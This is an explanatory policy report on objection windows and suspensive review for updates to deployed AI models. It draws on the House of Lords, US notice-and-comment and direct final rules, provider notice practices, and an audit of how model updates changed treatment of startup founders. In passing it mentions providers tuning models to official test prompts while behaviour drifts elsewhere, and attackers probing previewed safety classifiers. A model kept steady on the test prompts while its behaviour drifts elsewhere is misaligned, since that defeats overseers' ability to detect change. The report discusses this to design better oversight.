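# Objection windows and suspensive review for updates to deployed AI models

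## What a power to delay is, and how deployed models change today

A suspensive power, or suspensive veto, is a power to delay a decision for a limited time and make the decision-maker reconsider it. The British House of Lords is the best-known holder of one. Applied to AI, the idea would let people who depend on a model delay an update to it. An update here means any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour, such as a new version, a stricter safety filter or the model's replacement by another. No known regime gives affected users this power over a general-purpose model, so the evidence comes largely from partial cases and analogies with other fields.

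On 8 October 2026 Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model it had released eight weeks earlier. Developers use such a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the company's servers and name the model that should answer. According to its API changelog, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Programs that requested the retired model kept working, with Gemini 3.8 Flash answering instead.

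The newer model does better on most of the tests in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scores 90.8% against the older model's 81.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it scores 45.4% against 45.7%, a gap small enough to be noise. Nobody can tell from averages like these whether a particular clinic's summaries got better or worse.

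Only Google could have delayed the switch. A developer who wanted another month for testing could write to the company or stop using its service. The changelog contains no earlier warning, though Google also tracks shutdowns on a separate page. People who used the developer's product had no part in the decision and probably never learned of the switch.

### The House of Lords

The Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, could once in effect veto legislation. They blocked the 1909 budget, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, and a 1911 law then left them a power to delay most bills by up to two parliamentary sessions. A second law in 1949 cut the delay to one year.

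The *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended, limits how long the House of Lords can delay a bill. A money bill, which deals only with taxation and public spending, becomes law without the Lords' consent if they have not passed it unamended within one month. The House of Commons, the elected chamber, can enact most other bills without that consent by passing the same bill in two successive sessions. At least a year must separate the bill's second reading (the debate on its principle) in the Commons in the first session from its final passage there in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill a month before each session ends, so the delay is at least 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* gives the delay as "about a year". The Lords keep a full veto over any bill to prolong a parliament beyond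 five years.

The terms leave little room for dispute. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that the Commons has met the conditions, and no court may question the certificate. The returning bill must be identical to the original, apart from changes that the lapse of time requires and amendments that the Lords made. The Act also fixes the default at expiry. When the delay runs out, the bill becomes law unless the Commons directs otherwise.

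Governments have used the longer procedure only seven times since 1911. One was for the 1949 Act, which shortened the delay the Lords could impose. The Commons passed it in 1947, and it became law two years later, after the Lords had used the longer delay against it. The count of seven understates the procedure's effect. On three other occasions the government brought a bill back and the Lords gave way. The Hansard Society adds that the Lords often back down in the first session because they know they can lose, and that nobody can estimate how often.

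The Lords are an awkward model for AI in one respect. They must eventually yield to the Commons because voters elect the Commons and not the Lords, but no one elects an AI developer. If the developer is to have the last word, it must be because it is responsible for the system's safety and pays to run it, and because a permanent user veto could keep a faulty model in service.

The two classical reasons for delay apply better to model updates. Delay allows new information to arrive before a decision becomes hard to undo, and it gives the losing side time to make its case. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and then restored it, which had something like both effects. By OpenAI's own account (2026), some paying subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move their work, and after the episode it learned more about how people used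 the model from day to day. The subscribers had no right to the extra time.

### Five powers, from notice to veto

Ranked by strength, suspension falls in the middle of the powers that people might hold over an update. The examples below are invented, although notice of the first kind is common.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn of the decision before it takes effect | A provider emails developers 60 days before it shuts a model down |
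| Comment | Respond to a proposal before the decision is final | A provider publishes a draft of new standing instructions for its chatbot and takes comments for two weeks |
| Suspension | Stop the decision from taking effect for a fixed time | An objection from a teachers' association keeps the old safety filter in place for 30 days |
| Mandatory reconsideration | Oblige the decision-maker to decide again, with published reasons | The provider must answer the teachers' objection in writing before it changes the filter |
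| Absolute veto | Block the decision for good | A regulator forbids the new filter, however often the provider decides in its favour |

A full suspensive power both delays a change and requires the decision-maker to reconsider it. A provider that only has to delay can wait out the 30 days and carry on as planned, and one that only has to reconsider can do so after users have already had to absorb the change. The Lords' power does both, but it requires little reconsideration, since the Commons can pass the bill again without giving the Lords reasons. Rights to comment also vary in strength, and a stronger form requires US agencies to answer the significant comments they receive when making rules.

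### How a hosted model changes

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and the user never holds a copy. Several parts work together to answer a request, and the provider can replace any of them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes by layer. The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider changes them by training the model further, distilling it into a smaller one, or quantizing it, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to save computation.

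Around the weights lies everything else that shapes an answer:

- the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words
- classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for harmful content
- retrieval, which supplies outside documents for the model to draw on
- tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- routing, the rules for which model gets which request
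- the amount of computation the model may spend on an answer.

Above these comes the surface. A company's chatbot and its API may behave differently even where both carry the same model name.

A change outside a model's weights can be large enough for users to notice. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government placed export controls on it. The model came back on 1 July with the same weights and a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops a reported method of getting round the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, even a harmless one, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

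Companies also remove tools and settings. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company removed canvas, a workspace for writing and coding beside the chat, from two GPT-5.5 models, though paying users could still use it in older models until those were removed too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the newest version of the company's API returns an error when software tries to set the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

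An alias is a general name that a provider points at whichever version of a model it currently prefers, so software that calls an alias can start using a different model without any change to its own code. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in service through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Software developers who want to avoid this can often call a pinned version, a fixed earlier model that stays available after a newer one appears, until the provider retires it. Anthropic promises that its pinned models stay the same, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long a fairness audit of a language model stays valid, reports that the promise leaves out infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

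Facchini separates two kinds of change by whether the name still refers to the same model. In "product drift" it does not, because the provider has replaced, redirected or retired the model. In "version drift" the model stays the same but the provider changes how it serves it. Product drift usually comes with a date, while version drift mostly does not, although the Fable 5 classifier was announced a day ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini found no document that dates a particular reconfiguration. This lack of dates is a serious gap for any right to object, because an objection window is a fixed period after notice in which people can lodge objections before an update takes full effect, and it cannot open without that notice.

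The provider makes nearly all of these decisions alone. Cloud companies that host other firms' models make some decisions of their own. For instance, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September. A business that builds on an API chooses which of the models still on offer to call. Governments occasionally intervene, and Anthropic worked closely with US officials on the Fable 5 classifier. Users' role was to wait, and Anthropic thanked them for waiting.

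### What notice users get now

The clearest picture of current practice comes from Facchini, who coded 43 passages from the public documentation and terms of five model providers and of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. Facchini read all of them on 29 October 2026. For generally available models (those past the preview stage), the stated notice before retirement ranges from none to six months. The findings are below, along with the retirements of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own lists.

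| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice in practice | What the contract allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5: 6 months | OpenAI may update its services; the customer may terminate if functionality falls materially |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months | Discontinuation after "reasonable prior notice", with no number of days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Termination on 30 days' notice |
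| Google | None for stable versions | gemini-2.0-flash: about 3.5 months; gemini-3.7-flash: redirected on 8 October 2026 | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date only | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave half of what it had promised. Mistral, a French developer, announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire mistral-large-2411, and did so on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and its list of retirements confirms both dates. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires one, but it gave no reason in this case.

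Two cases are too few to judge the industry, and the companies' own lists show that they kept to their notice periods for other models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. It also gave GPT-5.1 six months, in a notice sent only two weeks before the short one for gpt-4.1. Anthropic kept to its 60 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the dates it has set for Claude Opus 4.5 do too. Facchini was also the only coder, assisted by a language model, and saw only public documents; large customers may have negotiated better terms. The evidence does not support a charge of habitual bad faith, since providers often keep these promises, but nothing in the public contracts obliges them to.

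The finding on contract terms is firmer. Facchini found no clause in any contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of model changes, and in every contract the provider reserves the right to change or end the service. Anthropic's 60 days appear in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and a provider can rewrite its documentation at any time.

Ordinary chatbot users tend to get less warning than developers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers using the model through the API had until January 2027, after three months' notice. Notice periods within ChatGPT also vary. In May 2026, OpenAI allowed 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

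Even the longest of these periods belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder. OpenAI says they give customers time to evaluate a replacement, test it and finish migrating. A customer can use the time to leave but cannot make the company reconsider. The warning emails go to customers who actively use the model, not to people affected by its use, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter screens with it.

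Complaints sometimes work even when the company is free to ignore them. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" for covertly limiting the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June, the day after the model's release, that Anthropic had reversed the policy.

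## Which changes would open an objection window

An objection window needs a test, fixed in advance, for which updates are material, meaning large enough to trigger a procedural duty. Even routine maintenance can alter a model's answers, so a provider that had to hear objections before every change could hardly keep the model running. But if the provider never had to hear objections, it could change how the model treats whole groups of people and call that maintenance too.

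*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) works through this dilemma for AI that US federal agencies use in their own decisions. Agencies reported 3,611 such uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Suppose a model recommends which disability claims an agency should grant, and after retraining it recommends far fewer. Claimants then face what amounts to a new rule, though nobody has amended the old one. But if the agency had to follow the full procedure for changing a rule at every retraining, it would soon stop retraining, because the procedure is slow. The recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air changed one number, took three years, and required officials to process 700,000 comments.

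### Caputo's test for government AI

Caputo's answer is a "material-model-change trigger", which applies when an update significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. He offers four factors for judging this:

- effects on outcomes, such as a change in the share of claims the agency approves, or in how approvals fall across protected groups. The agency sets a threshold beforehand, and a larger shift presumptively calls for more process
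- effects on reasoning, as when a model that relied on work history comes to rely on medical evidence. Claimants then need to send different papers, even if the approval rate has not moved
- effects on populations, as when an update makes the system more accurate overall and less accurate for one group
- effects on architecture, as when the agency moves to a different kind of model instead of retraining the old one on new data.

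Reasoning is the hardest of these to measure. Caputo suggests running the same test cases before and after retraining, and using interpretability tools to check whether the network's internal activity has changed. Almost any retraining will change that activity, so a difference alone doesn't show whether the model now makes decisions for different reasons.

After a material change, the agency would have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact, in more detail for larger changes. This is less than notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and answers the significant ones before the rule is final. Nobody would gain a right to reply or to hold the update back. Caputo's material-change trigger could be used to decide when an objection window should open, but the window would be an addition to his proposal.

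Caputo bases the trigger on the "logical outgrowth" test. If an agency's final rule differs so much from its proposed rule that affected people could not have seen the change coming, the agency must let them comment again. Caputo reasons that a large model change also gives people a rule they could not have anticipated, even if the rule's text stays the same.

One obstacle is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision. It bars courts from imposing notice-and-comment requirements beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act when an agency changes an interpretive rule, which states how the agency reads the law. Caputo replies that his trigger depends on substance. In his view, when a model change materially alters the standard an agency applies, the agency has in fact amended its rule, and the Act's existing process for amendments should apply.

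This reply supports a heavier procedure than he wants. An agency that made a rule through notice and comment must use notice and comment again to amend it, and his duty to notify and explain was meant to avoid that. A statute could resolve the tension, because *Perez* limits what courts may demand and leaves Congress free to impose a lighter duty.

None of this law binds private developers. The four factors apply to commercial models better than the legal argument does, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single approval rate to monitor, so someone would first have to choose the tasks on which to measure approval.

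### Three triggers for commercial models

Abraham and Bucknall wrote their triggers for commercial models, with the EU's AI Act in mind. They complain that governance frameworks rarely tie phrases such as "material change" to a measurable threshold. They would replace such phrases with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
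| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on a suite of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full; its legal classification may also need another look |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, for example in how reliably they keep to a required format | Update the documentation |
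| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tools, the computing budget or the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The proposal leaves open where the thresholds should lie and which behaviours matter most. It also covers only testing and disclosure, so a right to object would again have to be added.

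One large advantage of the component trigger is that it requires no measurement, because the provider knows when it has edited a system prompt. But any edit would set it off, even a spelling correction, so it is a poor reason to delay an update. It is better suited to a public log. Outsiders could use the dated entries to test the model's behavior before and after each change, and a measured shift could then open the objection window.

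People can object only to changes they know about, and providers currently disclose little. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions covering topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 (44.4%), with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine put a version or date in their model names, and eight keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version of a model the chatbot is using.

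No provider lets an outsider match the model that answers a request to the safety evaluation published for it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers systems named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request a version named gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not say how these names correspond. Anthropic comes closest because it names the exact version it evaluated, but users still have to trust that they are getting that version.

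The scorecard covers only what providers make public, so we can't infer from a low score how carefully a company tracks changes internally. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall show that better records are feasible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who has noted the code can later check that the system is the same.

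### How updates changed the treatment of startup founders

Facchini found evidence that updates change how models treat groups of people. In the audit, language models played a venture capital investor. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The profiles varied the founder's gender, origin and university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

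Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts. Founders from elite universities received 16,950 euros more on average than other founders in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026, a drop from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over those with white American names in 2025, but it disappeared in 2026.

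Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked differed between the two years by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which groups answers by founder name and corrects for testing nine effects at once. There is therefore good evidence that gpt-4.1's treatment of founders changed, but weaker evidence of how it changed. The cause is unknown, because OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced it, and Facchini's 2025 records do not show which model answered.

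The change from DeepSeek-V3.1 to its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was much larger. The gap in average investment between founders from elite universities and other founders rose from 31,421 euros to 75,055. These averages count a refusal as zero, so they reflect both how often a model invests and how much. The older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than the others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap shrank from 30,435 euros to 9,403. The preference for elite universities had mostly shifted from how much the model invested to whether it invested.

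These findings support only limited conclusions. Facchini measured the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so the difference between them could also reflect anything else that changed that year. Facchini tested only one pair on the same day, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its successor. The gap rose from 12,966 euros with gpt-4.1 to 24,987 with its successor, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The founders were fictional, the task was a single kind of decision, and Facchini settled on the hypotheses about change over time after collecting the data from the first two dates. Facchini also does not call the preference for elite universities unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and the preference might make economic sense.

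The audit also shows that a threshold's unit can determine whether an update opens an objection window. From an older Mistral model to a newer one, the gap fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, because the newer model varied its investments less. A threshold in standard deviations might therefore have opened a window for an update that counted as an improvement in euros.

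Ordinary variation can also exceed a threshold. The elite advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI successor, moved from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single run. That shift would have exceeded a threshold of 0.10, even though nobody had knowingly changed the model. Tracking more measures makes false alarms more likely. If nine independent measures each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so in 37% of comparisons where nothing has changed. A provider would need to run the same version several times to learn its normal range before anyone could set a sensible threshold.

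### Triggers in existing law

Lawmakers have already written some tests for modified models, although for other purposes. In the EU, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI set an indicative threshold for substantial modification, based on the amount of computing used to modify the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. The amount of computing is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a weak guide to what users will notice, since a new system prompt requires no training.

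California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their reports.

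The California statute does not define "substantially modified" in that section. Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer thus writes its own test, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about whether it complies. Anthropic has also used "substantially modified" in its proposals for transparency rules. A more basic weakness of the California test as a trigger for objections is that the developer may publish the report on the day of the change.

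Manufacturers of medical devices must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration again when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. But under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their impact will be. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

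A chatbot provider could put such a plan through an objection window once. It might propose to retrain a safety classifier as often as it liked, as long as the classifier blocked less than 2% of harmless requests on an agreed set of tests. People could object to that limit. Updates within it would then go ahead at once, and an update outside it would open a new window. This would spare users and providers a dispute over every release, but people would have to judge changes before experiencing them, and a general-purpose model has far more uses to anticipate than a medical device does.

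### Five updates under each test

The table applies these tests to five updates, four from the companies' recent record and one from Facchini's audit. No regulator has classified any of them this way, and several entries depend on thresholds that nobody has set.

| Update | Caputo's factors | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | EU compute threshold | California's test | Pre-approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
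| Anthropic brings back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety classifier | Probably material for programmers, who see more harmless requests blocked | Component; capability too if refusals shift enough | Not met: the weights are unchanged | Depends on Anthropic's own criteria | Within a plan that covers classifiers and limits wrongful blocks |
| Google redirects Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown until someone tests the task in question | Component (routing); probably capability | Not met: redirecting requests involves no training | Any report was due when Google released 3.8 Flash | Outside, unless the plan covers successors |
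| OpenAI reconfigures the infrastructure behind an unchanged model | Material only if outcomes or reasoning shift enough | Drift, if answers move enough | Not met | Probably not met | Within a plan that requires regular testing |
| An investor replaces DeepSeek-V3.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Material if the measured gap holds: outcomes and populations both shift | Probably capability, though general benchmarks could miss the gap | Depends on training, whatever the effect on founders | A report on the new model, if the law covers it | Outside, if the plan limits gaps between groups |
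| OpenAI removes the canvas workspace from two GPT-5.5 models | Fits none of the four well | Component (tools) | Not met | Probably not met | Within a plan that lists the removal |

The EU and California tests miss most of what would matter to an objector because they weren't written for objectors. Even a full California report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cover catastrophic risk and could omit the founders.

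The removal of canvas shows a gap in Caputo's test. His factors suit decisions about benefits, where an update changes who gets what. But people who build their work around a tool lose something when it is removed, even if the model's answers stay just as good. The GPT-4o subscribers objected to this kind of loss. A trigger for objections would need another factor to cover the removal of something people rely on.

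For commercial models, a reasonable arrangement would log every component change publicly. It would open an objection window when an update shifts outcomes beyond the model's normal variation, shifts them for a particular group, or removes a feature or model in regular use. Urgent safety fixes would need separate treatment.

### Small steps and tuned tests

A developer could stay under any threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. If a window opens only when an update moves an approval rate by more than 5 percentage points, ten updates that each lower the rate by 2 points would cut it by 20 points without opening a window. DeepSeek made ten releases under the single name deepseek-chat, so developers do have this opportunity, although nobody has shown that DeepSeek used it to avoid scrutiny.

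The remedy is to compare each update with the last version that went through an objection window, regardless of any updates in between. In the same example, the third update would bring the total to 6 points and open a window. Caputo's comparison of a model before and after retraining would miss this accumulation unless the "before" version stayed fixed. The California statute does not specify which earlier version to use for the comparison.

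A fixed baseline would require the provider to keep the test prompts, the settings and the old model's answers, because the old model may no longer exist when the comparison is due. Facchini could compare gpt-4.1 across a year only because the 2025 prompts survived in a file. The provider would also need to keep small changes separate. If it bundles an unpopular change with several improvements, the average can rise while one group does worse, so the comparison has to cover each group separately.

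Developers can also tune a model to the test. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could keep its results steady on the official prompts while the model's behaviour drifted elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders hold a private set, either of which they expect to reduce the problem without ending it. Private prompts make objecting harder, because people who want to object need to know what the test found, and a provider cannot answer a complaint about results it has never seen. Disclosing the prompts after each round and then replacing them would meet both needs, but some prompts would have to stay the same from round to round because the new results would otherwise not be directly comparable with the old baseline.

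A fixed measure can fail even when nobody is gaming it. A rule that measured only the sums paid to funded founders would have shown a large improvement at DeepSeek, even though the new model was turning down far more founders from ordinary universities than from elite ones. Measuring the whole decision, including refusals, would have revealed this disparity. Facchini offers no evidence that DeepSeek intended it.

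Outside testers are more likely to catch such shifts than a list of measures drawn up years earlier, and user complaints may reveal others. But the providers' contracts hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses against competing products that could also cover it. They propose legally protecting good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance, provided testers disclose their methods and notify the provider within a fixed period.

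## Comment periods before an update takes effect

When an update opens an objection window, people need something specific to object to, and someone at the provider has to answer them. US rulemaking has a detailed procedure for both, but it is only an analogy for model updates.

A US agency that wants to make a rule publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone interested can then send in written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) puts the comment period at 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule. After considering the comments, the agency publishes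 the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The section does not mention a duty to answer comments, but courts have added one. When someone challenges a rule, the agency must show that it considered and responded to any comment that raised a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Mark and Scher describe a duty to respond to all comments, but the Supreme Court's wording in *Perez* covers only significant ones.

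A court can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The agency can adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposed if it gives adequate reasons.

### The same steps for a model update

Suppose a provider plans to replace the classifier that screens health questions in its chatbot, and the new one will block more questions about medication doses. The table compares the steps of US rulemaking with what this provider might do.

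| Step for a US agency | Counterpart for the provider |
|---|---|
| Publish the proposed rule | Publish the planned change, the reason for it and the test results |
| Take written comments | Take objections for 30 days while the old classifier stays in place |
| Answer significant comments | Have the executive who approves the release answer each distinct objection in writing |
| State the rule's basis and purpose | Publish the decision, with any changes made in response |
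| Wait 30 days | Give users time to adjust or leave |
| Defend the rule in court | Defend the answers before a regulator or court, if a law or contract provides for it |

A provider that announced only "safety improvements in health conversations" would give a nurse nothing to work with. Useful notice would include four things:

- a marked-up copy of the behaviour specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave
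- answers from the old and new systems to the same prompts, with several answers to each, because they vary from run to run
- results by group, such as how often each classifier blocks harmless questions in English and in Spanish
- preview access, so that people can send their own prompts to the new version before it becomes the default.

Preview access is the most valuable of these because the provider selects everything else. It is also the most expensive, since the provider must run two versions at once. Previewing a safety classifier also carries a risk, because attackers could spend the 30 days looking for ways around it. The provider could limit previews of such changes to vetted testers and publish the sample answers for everyone else.

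A comment period for model updates should cover looser filters as well as stricter ones. US agencies can skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect if the rule relieves a restriction, on the reasonable assumption that few people need time to prepare for more freedom. That exemption is a poor fit for model updates, because a provider that loosens an image filter gives its users more freedom but may harm the people in the pictures.

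The same section of the Act gives interested people a right to petition an agency at any time to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A similar right would be useful against silent updates, which people discover only after the updates take effect.

Enforcement is the largest gap in the analogy. A provider could promise in its contracts to answer objections, but only customers could enforce that promise. A statute could let a regulator check whether the provider had dealt with every significant objection. If the regulator applied the US courts' standard, it would examine the provider's reasons but leave the choice of classifier to the provider.

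### The direct final rule

Ordinary notice and comment delays a rule even if nobody objects to it. The same procedure would needlessly delay the many model updates that nobody minds. US agencies have a shorter procedure, the direct final rule, for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. The agency publishes a finished rule and asks for comments at the same time. The rule takes effect on a stated date unless someone submits a "significant adverse comment". If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and must use ordinary notice and comment if it still wants to adopt it.

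For direct final rules, ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends taking comments for at least 30 days and then generally waiting another 30 before the rule takes effect. A single significant adverse comment is enough to require the agency to withdraw the rule. Such a comment explains why the rule would be inappropriate, which may include challenging its premise, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. The agency can publish an ordinary proposal alongside the direct final rule, so that the longer procedure is already under way if it has to withdraw.

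This is the closest existing match to an objection window. In the invented example, the provider would announce the new classifier with its evidence and a start date. If nobody objected, the classifier would go live on that date. But if a hospital pharmacist showed that it blocked questions nurses routinely ask, the old classifier would stay in place while the provider took and answered further comments. The objection would delay the update and lead to a second decision, but the provider could still adopt the classifier.

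In US rulemaking, the agency decides whether an objection is significant, and it can write a narrow test. For a rule rescinding its old financial assistance rules, the Department of Energy (2025) required significant comments to raise a serious issue about "each of the independent grounds for the rule". Under that test, an agency that gave three independent grounds could disregard a comment that refuted two of them. The department also allowed itself to answer significant comments in a new final rule instead of withdrawing the first one. Under a similar test, an AI provider that justified its classifier on grounds of safety, cost and legal risk could disregard the pharmacist's objection unless it raised a serious issue about all three.

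The Department of Energy's handling of other direct final rules shows that an agency can respond to objections by delaying a rule it had promised to withdraw. In May 2025 the department issued four that would have rescinded civil rights and sex discrimination regulations. E&E News' *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry* reports that the department received tens of thousands of negative comments and postponed all four from July to September. One of the notices, the department's *Rescinding New Construction Requirements Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* (2025), gives the significant adverse comments as the reason for the delay. A later notice records that the department had promised to withdraw one of the May rules if it received such comments. Instead, it moved the effective date to September, then to December, and then by another 90 days, without withdrawing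 the rule.

In 2026 the US Department of Energy proposed expiry dates for some of its regulations through a direct final rule, with comments open until 29 June. One commenter pointed out that the regulations would lapse automatically even if the department never held the further comment periods it was promising. The department withdrew the rule and turned to ordinary notice and comment, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) by the US law firm Foley & Lardner.

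A provider would have at least as much reason as an agency to find objections insignificant. An objection window therefore needs someone outside the company to judge whether an objection is significant, and if it is, the update should be withdrawn automatically. The window would also have to be shorter than the American one. ACUS's two 30-day periods total 60 days, longer than the eight weeks between the release and retirement of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

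### Commenting on a text when the model may not follow it

An agency changes a rule by changing its text. A behaviour specification is weaker because it describes what the developer wants, and the model may do something else. People could win a change to the text without any change in the model's answers, which could also change while the text stayed the same.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models may not match the Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the Spec. It cannot cover every situation that users will create, and a model that gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons may behave differently elsewhere. The Spec also leaves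 out much of the product around the model, such as memory and monitoring.

Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers might respond to public input by changing only the specification and not the model's behaviour. He wants developers to report test results for every behaviour in the specification, keep measuring after release, and publish an account of each serious departure from it. A comment period on a specification would not have prevented one of his examples, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025.

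Chan notes that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence to a specification in tests may mean little, and that developers under pressure to prove adherence might write vaguer specifications or leave out the behaviours that are hardest to achieve. Either response would also make objecting harder, since people cannot easily object to a vague promise.

Commenters need the written specification as well as the new model's answers. A person who dislikes a refusal cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the provider intended it, and so whether to report a bug or argue against the policy. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for publishing its Model Spec. Sample answers also cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try.

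A workable notice would contain both the text and the model's answers, and people could object to a mismatch between them. The provider would have to freeze the version under comment, since otherwise it might release a different model from the one people had tested. If it retrained the model to meet an objection, it would have to publish new answers. A large enough change would reopen the comment period, much as the logical outgrowth test requires of agencies.

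### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

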